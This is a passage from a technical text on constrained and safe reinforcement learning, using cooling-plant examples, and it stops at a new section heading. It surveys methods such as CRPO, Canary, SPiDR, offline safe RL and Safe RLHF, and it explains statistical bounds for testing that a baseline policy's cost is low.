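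*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses two cost thresholds. Recovery starts when the cost exceeds the limit and continues until the cost has fallen to a lower threshold. With a limit of 0.10 and a lower threshold of 0.07, the search in the table would keep lowering cost through all six steps, while CRPO with a limit of 0.10 would switch to training for reward after the third step at the latest. The policy at the end of recovery is a natural candidate for a baseline, and the operator should save a copy before training for reward resumes.

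Constrained PPO's recovery update is also gentler on reward than CPO's. If the limit can be met without giving up reward, the update lowers cost as far as possible while preserving reward. Otherwise, the method searches for the update that meets the limit with the smallest loss of reward. In a task where a simulated point robot circles near a boundary, removing the recovery update raised both reward and cost, and the cost reached 15, clearly above the limit. Xuan and colleagues have not proved that the method converges.

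All these rules limit the average. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability ε that an episode's total cost exceeds a limit ℓ. They use Cantelli's inequality, which says that for a policy whose cost has mean μ below ℓ and variance σ², this probability is at most

σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

Their algorithm, Canary, chooses among three kinds of update:

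1. If no policy in the trust region has an estimated mean within ℓ, it lowers the mean as far as possible.
2. If some policy does, but none also meets Cantelli's condition for ε, it keeps the mean within ℓ and gets as close to the condition as it can.
3. If some policy meets both conditions, it raises reward subject to both.

The order matters because Cantelli's inequality is useless when the mean is high. None of the three updates guarantees that the new policy meets the probability limit. An update of the first kind may not lower the mean, because the theory only bounds how far the mean could rise.

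The condition separates the two controllers with an expected cost of 0.04. The first allows a single hot hour on 96 days in 100, and the second allows continuous heat on 4 days in 100. With ℓ = 0.10 and ε = 5%, Cantelli's bound is about 2% for the first controller, which passes, and 91% for the second, which fails. The true probability for the second is only 4%, so Canary would reject a controller that meets the requirement.

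Canary was similarly cautious in experiments. With ε = 2%, Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times on each of three simulated tasks. Canary settled within the limit in all 30 runs on one task and in 26 of 30 on each of the others. CPO, which was constrained directly on the frequency of violations, did so in only two of its 90 runs. However, on a walking robot with a limited battery, Canary earned an average reward of 81, compared with 203 for CPO. That reduction in reward is reasonable for a baseline.

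### What theory says about reaching the lowest cost

The strongest results concern tabular softmax policies, which have a separate parameter for every state and action. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that, with exact gradients and a chance of starting in every state, policy gradient eventually approaches the lowest cost, even though expected cost is not a convex function of these parameters and searches on non-convex functions can get stuck. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. These papers maximise reward, but their results apply to cost if the reward is set to minus the cost. In the example with two settings, the cost exceeds 0.02 by about 0.002 after 100 steps and 0.0002 after 1,000. It never reaches 0.02, because that would take an infinite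 θ.

Unlike a simulated plant, a real plant usually can't start in an arbitrary state. *Beyond Stationarity* (2023) proves that softmax policies with separate parameters for each step of a finite episode eventually converge. This setting is closer to a day of 24 decisions.

A convergence rate of 1/t can still come with an enormous constant. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems that require a huge number of gradient steps, even with exact gradients and a favourable start. In its bound, the number of states is raised to a power that grows exponentially with the effective horizon, which is roughly how many time steps ahead the costs count.

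Policy gradient can be slow even in the small example if it starts from a bad policy. Suppose an imitator has wrongly learned to choose the low setting with probability 0.999. The slope is then only 0.00028, and with a step size of 5 the search takes more than 700 steps to return to even odds. The natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by H⁻¹ as the recovery step does, takes five steps with the same step size. But it still requires knowing the high setting's cost, and this policy tries that setting only about once in 1,000 days.

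Xu and colleagues use the natural policy gradient in their proofs. For tabular softmax policies, they show that CRPO approaches the best safe policy from any starting point, and that the lost reward and the excess cost both shrink with the square root of the number of updates, so halving the error takes four times as many updates. They extend the result to softmax policies built on a two-layer neural network, under further assumptions and with an extra error. That error shrinks with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving it would take a network 256 times as wide.

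A baseline only needs a cost below the target, not the lowest possible cost, and the operator can test for that directly. The theorems are more useful for interpreting a search that stalls above the target. With a tabular policy and accurate gradients, the search may be slow, or no safe policy may exist. With a larger neural network, the search may also be stuck at a local minimum, in which case another starting point might work.

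### Stuck at a local minimum

Suppose that a controller chooses chiller A or chiller B at midnight and again at noon. Running A all day has a cost of 0.05 and running B all day has a cost of 0.12. Changing chillers at noon has a cost of 0.30, because the restart takes hours. The policy sees neither the clock nor which chiller is running, so it chooses A with the same probability p both times. Its expected cost is

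0.05p² + 0.12(1 − p)² + 0.60p(1 − p),

which is highest near p = 0.42. A search that starts at p = 0.50 moves towards A, and its cost approaches 0.05. A search that starts at 0.40 moves towards B and settles near 0.12, above the threshold, although a safe policy was available. Giving the policy more information removes the trap. If it could see which chiller was running, it would learn to stay with that one, and after that to begin the day with A.

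### Noisy and rare costs

Noise affects the decision to stop as well as the direction of each step. Suppose one day's cost has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the operator runs each policy in the table for 25 days. The average then has a standard error of 0.04, so the policy with a true cost of 0.114 would average below 0.10 more than a third of the time. A search that stopped at the first average below 0.10 would accept one of the three unsafe policies about half the time, because each new policy is another chance for noise to bring the average below 0.10.

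Adding two standard errors to each average cuts that risk to about 1%. But with 25 days per policy, the sum could not be as low as 0.07, because the average would have to be below zero. With 400 days per policy, the standard error falls to 0.01, and a policy needs a true cost of about 0.05 to have an even chance of passing. The search reaches that cost after nine steps, so the pessimistic test requires three extra steps and ten years of simulated days.

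Approximation errors have the same effect in larger problems. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO stayed close to its limits on every task they tried. Xuan and colleagues ran it on a partly different set of tasks and found that it exceeded the limit on four of them, which they attribute to errors in its approximations.

Rare costs are worse, because the data may contain no sign of them. If a vaccine store's policy allows one hot hour every 1,000 days, then 100 days of data will contain no hot hour about 90% of the time. The estimated cost and its gradient are then both zero, so the search stops with a policy that looks perfect. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of an estimated violation probability is about 1/(pN), where p is now that probability and N is the number of episodes. To estimate a probability of one in 1,000 to within about 10%, the search needs roughly 100,000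 episodes for every policy it tries. Canary avoids this problem when most episodes have some cost, because it learns from the size of ordinary costs, but that doesn't help in the vaccine store, where nearly every day has zero cost.

Cost shaping can help there. Achiam and colleagues use a learned model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and add that probability to each step's cost. Near misses then have a cost, so the search can adjust the policy before an accident happens. In their experiments, shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors. For the vaccine store, the operator could add a small cost for each hour the temperature is within a degree of the limit.

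### Safe but useless

A search that ignores reward may find a policy that is safe because it does almost nothing. Achiam and colleagues saw this when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle, with a fixed penalty for leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned high reward but broke the constraint massively, while a weight of 5 kept its costs down but it never learned to earn any reward.

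The baseline assumption allows such a policy, but a search that minimizes only cost also exploits whatever the cost function leaves out. If the cost counts only hours above the temperature limit, a policy that chills the office to 12 °C has zero cost. Before starting the search, the operator should therefore consider what the lowest-cost policy would do and add a cost for anything unacceptable. Stopping once the cost reaches its target also helps, because every further step moves the policy closer to that extreme.

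### The first policies are unsafe

In the worked example, the starting policy and the next two all exceed the threshold. Running each for 25 days in a real building would cause about 66 more hot hours than the threshold allows. To learn safely, cost policy gradient therefore needs either a harmless place to run policies, such as a simulator, or recorded data from which the operator can estimate costs without running them.

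Some policy gradient methods stay safe during the search, but they have to start from a safe policy. CPO's guarantee for each update assumes that the initial policy meets the constraints. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) uses a log barrier, which adds to the reward a multiple of the logarithm of each constraint's remaining slack. As the slack approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the search approaches the boundary only from the safe side. It is hard to choose steps small enough not to jump over the boundary but large enough to make progress. The logarithm is undefined outside the boundary, so the method can't repair an unsafe candidate, though it could improve a safe but wasteful baseline.

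### Safe RLHF: lowering the rate of harmful answers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is an early application of these ideas to a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to increase that reward. Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They used the harmlessness judgments, together with labels marking each answer as harmful or harmless, to train a cost model that gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. In the terms used so far, the question is the state, the whole answer is the action, and each episode has a single decision.

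"Safe RLHF" started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model trained to imitate 52,000 example answers to instructions. Human raters judged 53.08% of its answers to the test questions harmful. The model was then trained for three rounds with an adjustable weight on cost, as in OptPess-PrimalDual. From the second round onwards, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the questions that succeeded to the training set. After the third round, 2.45% of answers were harmful, and raters found the model more helpful than the original.

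The new questions and labels collected in each round probably contributed to this fall, so it can't be attributed entirely to the adjustable weight. But Dai and colleagues also compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one. A model that refuses everything is harmless but useless, so refusing to answer is comparable to overcooling the office.

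About one answer in 40 was still harmful, so the result would not qualify as a safe baseline under a strict limit. Dai and colleagues first limited the cost of every answer, but switched to limiting the average cost because the stricter version was hard to enforce. Very harmless answers can therefore offset harmful ones. The average is also calculated from the scores of the cost model, which classified between 85% and 96% of test answers correctly, depending on the round. Training took place in a fairly harmless setting, since the harmful answers went to paid raters and researchers, not the public.

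Later work has focused on these weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and extends it to provide one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other variants. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

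## Lowering cost in a simulator or on recorded data

Searching in a simulator or on recorded data avoids running high-cost policies on the real equipment. But the search lowers only a simulated or estimated cost, while the baseline assumption is about the cost in the real building.

### Why a policy can be safe only in the model

Suppose the cooling plant's operator tries 100 policies in a simulator. All of them have a true expected cost of 0.12, above the threshold of 0.10, and the simulator's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest simulated cost will be about 0.045. That policy looks best only because the simulator underestimates its cost the most. A gradient search has the same bias because it moves towards policies with low simulated cost, such as one that relies on a worn chiller to deliver its rated capacity.

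The usual remedy in robotics is domain randomisation, training one policy in many versions of the simulator with different masses, friction or motor strengths. When there is a safety constraint, the standard form limits the average cost over all the versions. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail even when every version is almost right. In a version of its example with simple numbers, the cost limit is 0.51. A rewarding action has a cost of 0.51 in every simulator but 0.52 in reality, and a cautious action has a cost of 0.50 in every simulator but 0.51 in reality. Training for reward selects the rewarding action, which exceeds the limit in reality. A search that only lowered cost would select the cautious action, so the example is mainly a warning against training for reward right up to the limit.

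Widening the range of simulators doesn't always help. As and colleagues made the range of a simulated race car's throttle setting up to four times as wide, but the resulting policies still broke the limit in a more realistic simulator. The training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which varying the throttle setting can't make up for.

### Requiring low cost in every plausible model

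The pessimistic approach begins by stating how wrong the model could be. Let μ(s, a) be the model's prediction of the next state and u(s, a) a bound on its error. The set of plausible systems, F, contains every system f for which

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ u(s, a)

for all states and actions. For a simulator, engineers have to supply u. For a model fitted to data, Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks and use βσ as the bound, where σ is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. The factor β has to be large enough for the set to contain the real system with high probability.

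A policy is safe in every plausible system if

max over f in F of V_c(π; f) ≤ τ,

where V_c(π; f) is the policy's expected cost in system f. This maximum is hard to compute, because F usually contains infinitely many systems and the worst one depends on the policy. The alternative is to run the policy only in the model and add a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain:

E_μ[ Σ ( c(s, a) + λu(s, a) ) ] ≤ τ.

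Here E_μ is the average over episodes in the model, and λ represents how much harm a given amount of model error could do. Under assumptions about noise and smoothness, Wendl and colleagues prove that the penalised cost is at least as high as the worst-case cost if λ is large enough. A policy that passes the penalised test is then safe in every system in F. Since only the cost function has changed, the search can use the same gradient methods.

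Suppose the states in the cooling plant's model are temperature bands, and let u be the largest possible error in the model's probabilities for the next band. The value of u is 0.03 near full load and 0 elsewhere. A "burst" policy lets the building warm up and then runs the chillers near full load for the six hours from noon. Its simulated cost is 0.05. An error after noon can add at most 12 hot hours, so λ = 0.5 is enough, by the same side-by-side argument that gave the Hε bound for an imitator. The penalty is 6 × 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.09, which raises the cost to 0.14, so the operator rejects the policy.

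A "steady" policy cools the building all day and comes near full load for only one hour, in the afternoon. The table compares the two policies, including their costs in three simulators from the set, whose chillers have full, slightly reduced and greatly reduced capacity.

| | Burst policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at full capacity | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Average over the three simulators | 0.077 | 0.058 |
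| Highest cost in the three simulators | 0.11 | 0.062 |
| Penalised cost | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The burst policy would pass under averaging, although it is unsafe if the chillers are badly worn. The penalised cost is higher than the worst of the three because it is calculated as if every error did the greatest possible harm. The steady policy passes with a margin of 0.03, even though it looks slightly worse at full capacity.

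Three simulators are only a sample from the set, so a cost below 0.10 in all of them would not have proved a policy safe. The penalty covers the whole set, but only if u is right. An operator who sets u too low will accept unsafe policies and won't find out until those policies run in the building.

### SPiDR: from simulator to robot

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute for simulator error, which nobody can measure in situations the real system has never met. At each training step, several randomised simulators each predict the next state from the same state and action. The penalty is λv(s, a), where v is the variance of these predictions, summed over the state's components. On three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within its limit.

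The proof that this penalty is large enough assumes that the real system is close to the average of the simulators. If every simulator makes the same mistake, their disagreement may not reveal it. In the experiments, SPiDR was still the only one of four methods to keep the simulated race car within its limit when the test included tyre forces that every simulator had left out.

As and colleagues also trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran five trials on a real remote-controlled race car and ten on a real Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car incurred a cost for hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and the robot for moving any joint too close to the end of its range. SPiDR kept the cost within the limit on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation kept it within the limit in simulation but far exceeded the limit on both real machines.

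With SPiDR's policies, the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, a comparison method designed to withstand model error, it followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, As and colleagues trained RAMU in a single simulator with its default settings, and they suggest it might do better with domain randomisation.

Training with a lower limit is a simpler form of caution. On the real car this reduced the cost, but even a training limit of zero, which the algorithm could not meet, did not reduce it enough. A lower limit also does not account for where the model is uncertain. For the cooling plant, a limit of 0.052 in simulation would rule out the steady policy and allow the burst policy.

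The results depend on λ. As and colleagues choose values that make the penalty about as large as the cost. They then run the policy trained with the largest value on the real system, and try smaller values until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe only if the largest value is large enough, which the engineers must judge from their knowledge of the simulator. An operator who wants a baseline should stop at the first value that keeps the measured cost within the limit, because lowering λ further reduces the margin below that limit.

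### How Wendl and colleagues made their starting policies

SOOPER, the learner that can hand control to its baseline partway through an episode, needs to start from a cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues produced such policies in several ways.

| Where the learner would run | What the starting policy learned from | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | Simulators with altered dynamics | SPiDR |
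| A simulated robot that seeks a goal among hazards | 2 million recorded transitions | MOPO with a primal-dual optimiser |
| A real race car | A simulator built from the laws of motion | Training in simulation |
| The same real car | 25,000 recorded transitions | MOPO with a primal-dual optimiser |

In the first group, differences between the training and test simulators represented the gap between simulation and reality. For a pole balanced on a cart, Wendl and colleagues varied the pole's length by up to 0.1 and the motor's strength by up to 1, in the simulator's units. For a two-legged walker, they varied the torso's length by up to 0.1 and the motors' strength by up to 5. They trained the simulated race car in a model without tyre forces and tested it in one with them.

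A transition is one recorded step, made up of a state, the action taken, and what followed. MOPO, a method for learning from recorded data, fits several models to the transitions and trains a policy inside them, adding a penalty where the models are uncertain. The primal-dual optimiser adds an adjustable weight on cost, like the one in OptPess-PrimalDual. In the real car experiment, Wendl and colleagues applied the uncertainty penalty to both reward and cost.

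The 25,000 transitions took about ten minutes to record, but they came from driving the real car with the policy trained in the simulator. So this experiment doesn't show that an operator can start from recorded data without already having a policy safe enough to collect the data.

Wendl and colleagues report that the policies trained on 2 million transitions met the limit and still earned a worthwhile reward. They show the starting policies' measured costs only in graphs and don't state how far below the limit they were. In simulation, they generally estimated costs from 128 episodes. Their theory requires the starting policy to meet the limit in every system in the initial set, which a low measured cost does not prove. SPiDR and MOPO use penalties to try to meet this requirement, but a successful training run does not prove that a policy meets it. The learner later kept within its limits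 on these tasks, which suggests that the starting policies were cautious enough there.

### Learning from recorded data alone

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data without running it. Many methods rely on a cost critic, a function Q_c(s, a) that estimates the future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Training adjusts this estimate to match the recorded cost of one step plus the critic's estimate for the next state and the action the new policy would take there. If the data contain no similar action, nothing corrects a wrong estimate, and training spreads the error back to earlier states.

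One response is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this conflicts with the cost limit when some of the recorded behaviour is unsafe. Their method instead treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous:

1. A separate network learns what the recorded actions look like and flags unusual ones. Training then pushes the estimated cost of the flagged actions above the limit, typically to 1.5 times the limit.
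2. When the method estimates future reward, it counts the reward after the next action only if that action's estimated cost is within the limit.
3. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimated reward, and any action whose estimated cost exceeds the limit counts as earning nothing.

This applies the cost limit to each action separately, although the limit is meant for a whole episode. If the building has already accumulated a cost of 0.08 by noon, an action with an estimated future cost of 0.09 is still allowed, even though it would bring the day's total to 0.17. On a very hot day, even the best action might have a future cost of 0.30. Every action then exceeds the limit and earns no reward, so the method doesn't favor the least harmful one. Gong and colleagues argue more generally that limits on single steps lose information about the whole episode, and that the resulting policies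 can be either unsafe or too cautious.

Their own method, trajectory classification, has no cost critic. It labels whole episodes desirable if they are safe and have high reward, and undesirable if they are unsafe or have low reward. It first trains a clone on all the data, then trains the policy to make desirable episodes more likely than the clone does, and undesirable ones less likely. Without the cloning step, the average cost on the eight BulletGym tasks rose from 0.52 to 2.71 times the limit.

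Trajectory classification uses cost only to sort episodes into safe and unsafe. A day with a cost of 0.11 counts against the policy as much as a day with a cost of 1, so the method suits a limit on the number of bad days better than a limit on expected cost. It can also treat lucky episodes as safe, such as cloudy days under a policy that gambles on the weather.

Boundary-to-region supervision, by Su and colleagues, applies budget-based cloning to safe episodes. Few recorded episodes use exactly the permitted amount, so the method adds the unused part to the budget at every step. A day with a total cost of 0.04 then starts with a budget of 0.10 and ends with 0.06 left. This lets the policy learn from every safe episode while always starting with the same budget.

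Their safety guarantee assumes that the accumulated error in the policy's implicit cost predictions fits within a reserve. Suppose the policy's predicted cost for a day is 0.06. If each hourly prediction is too low by 0.001, the true cost is 0.084, which is safe. If each is too low by 0.002, the true cost is 0.108, which is unsafe. Small errors in each prediction can therefore add up to an unsafe cost over a long episode.

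Gong and colleagues compared several methods on the DSRL datasets, which the cloning experiments also used. In the table, a cost above 1 exceeds the limit, and the reward is in brackets. BEAR-Lag keeps the policy close to the data and puts an adjustable weight on estimated cost.

| Method | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-penalised Q-learning | 2.79 (0.27) | 1.12 (0.33) | 0.06 (−0.06) |
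| BEAR-Lag | 2.70 (0.39) | 3.80 (0.48) | 0.39 (0.02) |
| Trajectory classification | 0.92 (0.40) | 0.52 (0.61) | 0.55 (0.53) |

The two methods with cost critics were unsafe in SafetyGym and BulletGym but earned almost no reward in MetaDrive. Results for single tasks vary even more. Su and colleagues report that constraint-penalised Q-learning had a cost of 12.51 times the limit on a task where a simulated car presses buttons. On a task with a four-legged robot, the same method had zero cost and a reward of −1.01, far below the worst episode in the data. Boundary-to-region supervision averaged a cost of 0.73 and a reward of 0.42 in SafetyGym.

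### Why wrong cost estimates cause both kinds of failure

Methods that use an adjustable weight on cost go wrong when the cost estimate is wrong. Suppose the cost limit is 0.10. If the estimate is always 0.05 too low, training for reward settles at a true cost of 0.15. If it is always 0.05 too high, training settles at a true cost of 0.05 and gives up reward unnecessarily. If it is always more than 0.10 too high, even a policy with zero true cost appears unsafe, so the weight keeps rising until reward hardly matters.

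Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that penalty methods struggle with recorded data partly because incomplete data bias the cost estimates, which then push the penalty weight in the wrong direction. On a live system, the measured cost would reveal the bias, but offline training has no such check.

A method's design can also bias its cost estimates upward or downward. Xu, Zhan and Zhu deliberately overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, and they acknowledge that the overestimates can spread to familiar actions nearby. Hu and colleagues train two cost critics and use the lower estimate, which Xu, Zhan and Zhu avoid doing for cost because it tends to produce underestimates. Hu and colleagues' method still outperformed its rivals across the 38 DSRL tasks. For a baseline, the higher estimate would be the better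 choice, because a baseline can lose reward but must not exceed the cost limit.

Another option is to avoid estimating a policy's cost from the data. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) combine ordinary offline reinforcement learning with an online optimisation algorithm. The practical version needs no offline estimate of a policy's value. They report that the method reliably kept to strict cost limits on the DSRL tasks.

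Data from a good controller contain few violations, which makes it hard to learn what is dangerous. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (2026) addresses this with a learned model of the system. If the model is accurate, the method becomes more cautious mainly in risky states. An inaccurate model can make the method too cautious in harmless states or cause it to miss dangerous ones.

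### Choosing where to search

An operator can also search on the real system itself, in supervised trials where a person or a trusted controller can take over.

| Where the search runs | What it requires | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A model of the equipment and a justified bound on its error | The cost is low in simulation and high on the first real days |
| Recorded data | Records of the actions the new policy will take, in the conditions it will meet | The estimated cost is low only because the data contain nothing to contradict it, or the policy is so cautious that it does almost nothing |
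| Supervised trials | A way to take over in time and a limit on the harm that trials may cause | Takeovers become frequent, or the trials themselves break the limit |

The cooling plant's records from October to May come from a single deterministic controller, which always applied the same setting in a given state. The records therefore contain little evidence of what another setting would have done. They are useful for cloning that controller but poorly suited to finding a different policy.

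The operator could make better use of the records by calibrating a simulator with them, with a larger penalty for states and settings they don't cover. For the summer, when the old controller has no margin, the operator could then search in the simulator for a policy with a penalised cost of 0.07 or less. If no policy meets that limit, the operator needs to learn more about the equipment, for example by measuring each chiller's true capacity, and should not just lower λ until a policy does.

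Supervised trials make sense after that, because they can reveal errors that the simulator and the records share. The operator can begin at weekends, when the office is empty and overheating would harm nobody, and keep someone on duty to start the spare chillers. But an empty office produces less heat than a full one, so a policy that works at weekends may still fail to keep the office cool on workdays.

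## Testing a candidate before relying on it

A policy with a low cost in a simulator, on recorded data or in a few trials is a good candidate, but somebody must check it before a learner relies on it. Huang and colleagues expect the baseline to be a solution already "verified to be safe", and engineers use that phrase for several kinds of evidence. They may have run the candidate many times and calculated a bound on its cost from the results, estimated its cost from another policy's data without running it, or proved that it is safe in a mathematical model of the system. A trial can succeed by luck, another policy's data may contain little about the candidate, and a proof may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate.

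### How many days a test needs

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, give a convenient form of Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound for this purpose. If each day's cost lies between 0 and 1, and the n test days are independent and follow the same distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true expected cost ≤ average measured cost + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

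Suppose a candidate for the cooling plant has a measured cost of 0.04, and the operator wants 99% confidence that its true cost is at most 0.07. Then δ is 0.01 and the last term can be at most 0.03, so n must be at least ln(100) / (2 × 0.03²), or about 2,560 days. That is seven years of records, or more than ten seasons if only the months from October to May count. Reducing the last term from 0.03 to 0.015 would require four times as many days.

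The 99% means that a candidate with a true cost above 0.07 would average 0.04 or less over 2,560 days at most 1% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular candidate is safe, which also depends on how likely the candidate was to be safe before the test. Hoeffding's inequality does not include that prior probability.

The number is so large because the inequality has to cover costs that swing between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. A candidate that averages 0.04 can't vary that much. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound makes use of this by measuring the variance V of the daily costs. It replaces the last term with

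√( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

If V is 0.003, about 550 days are enough. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term, which would require about 410 days even if every day had the same cost.

The kl inequality, which the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents, does almost as well without measuring the variance. It relies on the fact that, for a given average, costs vary most when every day is either perfect or a complete failure. The condition is

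n × [ m ln(m/p) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − p)) ] ≥ ln(1/δ),

where m is the measured average and p is the limit that the operator wants to establish. For 0.04 and 0.07, the bracket equals about 0.0081, so 570 days are enough.

| Bound | Days for one candidate | Days for 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2,560 | 4,220 |
| Empirical Bernstein, variance 0.003 | 550 | 865 |
| kl | 570 | 940 |

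The last column is for an operator who tests 20 candidates and wants to be free to pick any that passes. If each test has a 1% chance of approving an unsafe candidate, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so could be as high as 20%. Dividing the permitted 1% equally among the tests keeps the total within 1%, and replaces ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's bound with ln(20/δ). Choosing one candidate using other data and testing only that one needs less test data. The textbook warns that calling some data a test set doesn't make it one. If the operator tests a candidate, dislikes the result and tries another on the same days, the operator has used those days to choose the winner, so they no longer give an unbiased estimate of its cost.

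All these figures apply only if the candidate's cost averages 0.04 in the test. A candidate whose true mean cost is 0.04 would average more than that about half the time. With a variance of 0.003, it would need about 735 days of testing to have a 95% chance of passing the kl test.

### What a service record is worth

Few operators could test a new policy for two years, but many already have two years of data on the old controller. Collecting that data added no risk, because the plant had to run anyway. For a controller with a measured cost of 0.04, the kl inequality gives the following 99% bounds, with Hoeffding's bound after one season for comparison.

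| Record | Upper bound on expected cost | Margin below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| One season, Hoeffding | 0.137 | None |
| One season, kl | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Two seasons, kl | 0.073 | 0.027 |
| Three seasons, kl | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The operator vouched for a margin of 0.06 from October to May, provided the records covered enough days. After three seasons of records, the operator could therefore claim only about half that margin. The margin they can claim approaches 0.06 only as the record becomes very long.

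Days in a real plant are not independent either, because a heat wave or a faulty sensor affects many days in a row. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses independence to break a calculation about the total into a product of calculations about single days. In the extreme case where every day repeats the first, 1,000 days contain no more information than one.

For milder dependence, the operator can estimate the correlation between one day's cost and the next's. If the correlation is 0.5 and halves with every further day, the average is about as uncertain as if it came from a third as many independent days. Three seasons of data are then worth about one season of independent days, and the bound rises from 0.066 to about 0.090. This is an approximation, because the correlation is an estimate and may be higher in unusual weather.

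What counts as one trial also depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, points out that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects researchers tried, not how many times the robot picked them up. Likewise, 700 days in one building count as one trial if the operator wants to use the same controller in other buildings. *Physical AI* notes that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated.

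### Rare harmful events

The vaccine store needs a limit on the probability p that a day contains any hot hour at all. If days are independent, a policy gets through n days without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for early trials of medical treatments. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n. It is 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Fifty is also the number of hardware trials per task and condition that one leading robotics group uses, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, which says that the group chose it without deriving it.

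After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. A clean day has no cost and no day can cost more than 1, so the expected cost is also at most 0.01, well below the office's threshold of 0.10. Even 29 clean days would bring the bound just below that threshold.

For the vaccine store, 300 clean days prove much less. A policy that spoils the stock once every 1,000 days would pass the same test 74% of the time. Ruling it out would take about 3,000 clean days, or eight years. The test also provides no evidence about weather that didn't occur or events that the sensors missed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The store's operator should likewise check whether the sensors were close enough to the stock to detect a warm corner.

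A single failure substantially increases the number of trials needed. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is at most 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 with one. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates learned policies without looking inside them, uses a looser standard of 5% at 90% confidence for a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit. Meeting it takes about 45 episodes without a failure, or 77 with one. The number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the maximum allowed, so *CORE-RL* recommends running more episodes only while the early results leave a realistic chance of passing.

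Giving up early on a bad candidate is harmless, but extending a failed test makes a bad candidate more likely to pass. Suppose the operator plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and continues to 473, hoping to see no more. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1% now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Sequential tests correct for repeated looks at the data. *Physical AI* describes one for comparing robot policies that needs up to 32% fewer trials at the same reliability.

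Clustering makes clean records look especially reassuring. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe failures with two numbers: x, the overall failure rate, and λ, the probability that one failure directly follows another. The probability of n clean trials is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1).

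With x at 1%, this gives the following chances of 300 clean days in a row.

| Probability that a bad day follows a bad day | Average run of bad days | Chance of 300 clean days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent days) | About 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 73% |

If failures cluster in ten-day heat waves, a policy with the failure rate that the test was meant to exclude will usually pass. Salako and Zhao let an assessor state how much they doubt that test results are independent, then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt. For a nuclear power plant's protection system, they find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They accept the assumption as reasonable when the system rarely has to act and returns to its normal state in between. The cooling plant doesn't meet these conditions, because it acts every hour in weather that lasts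 for days.

### Estimating cost from another policy's data

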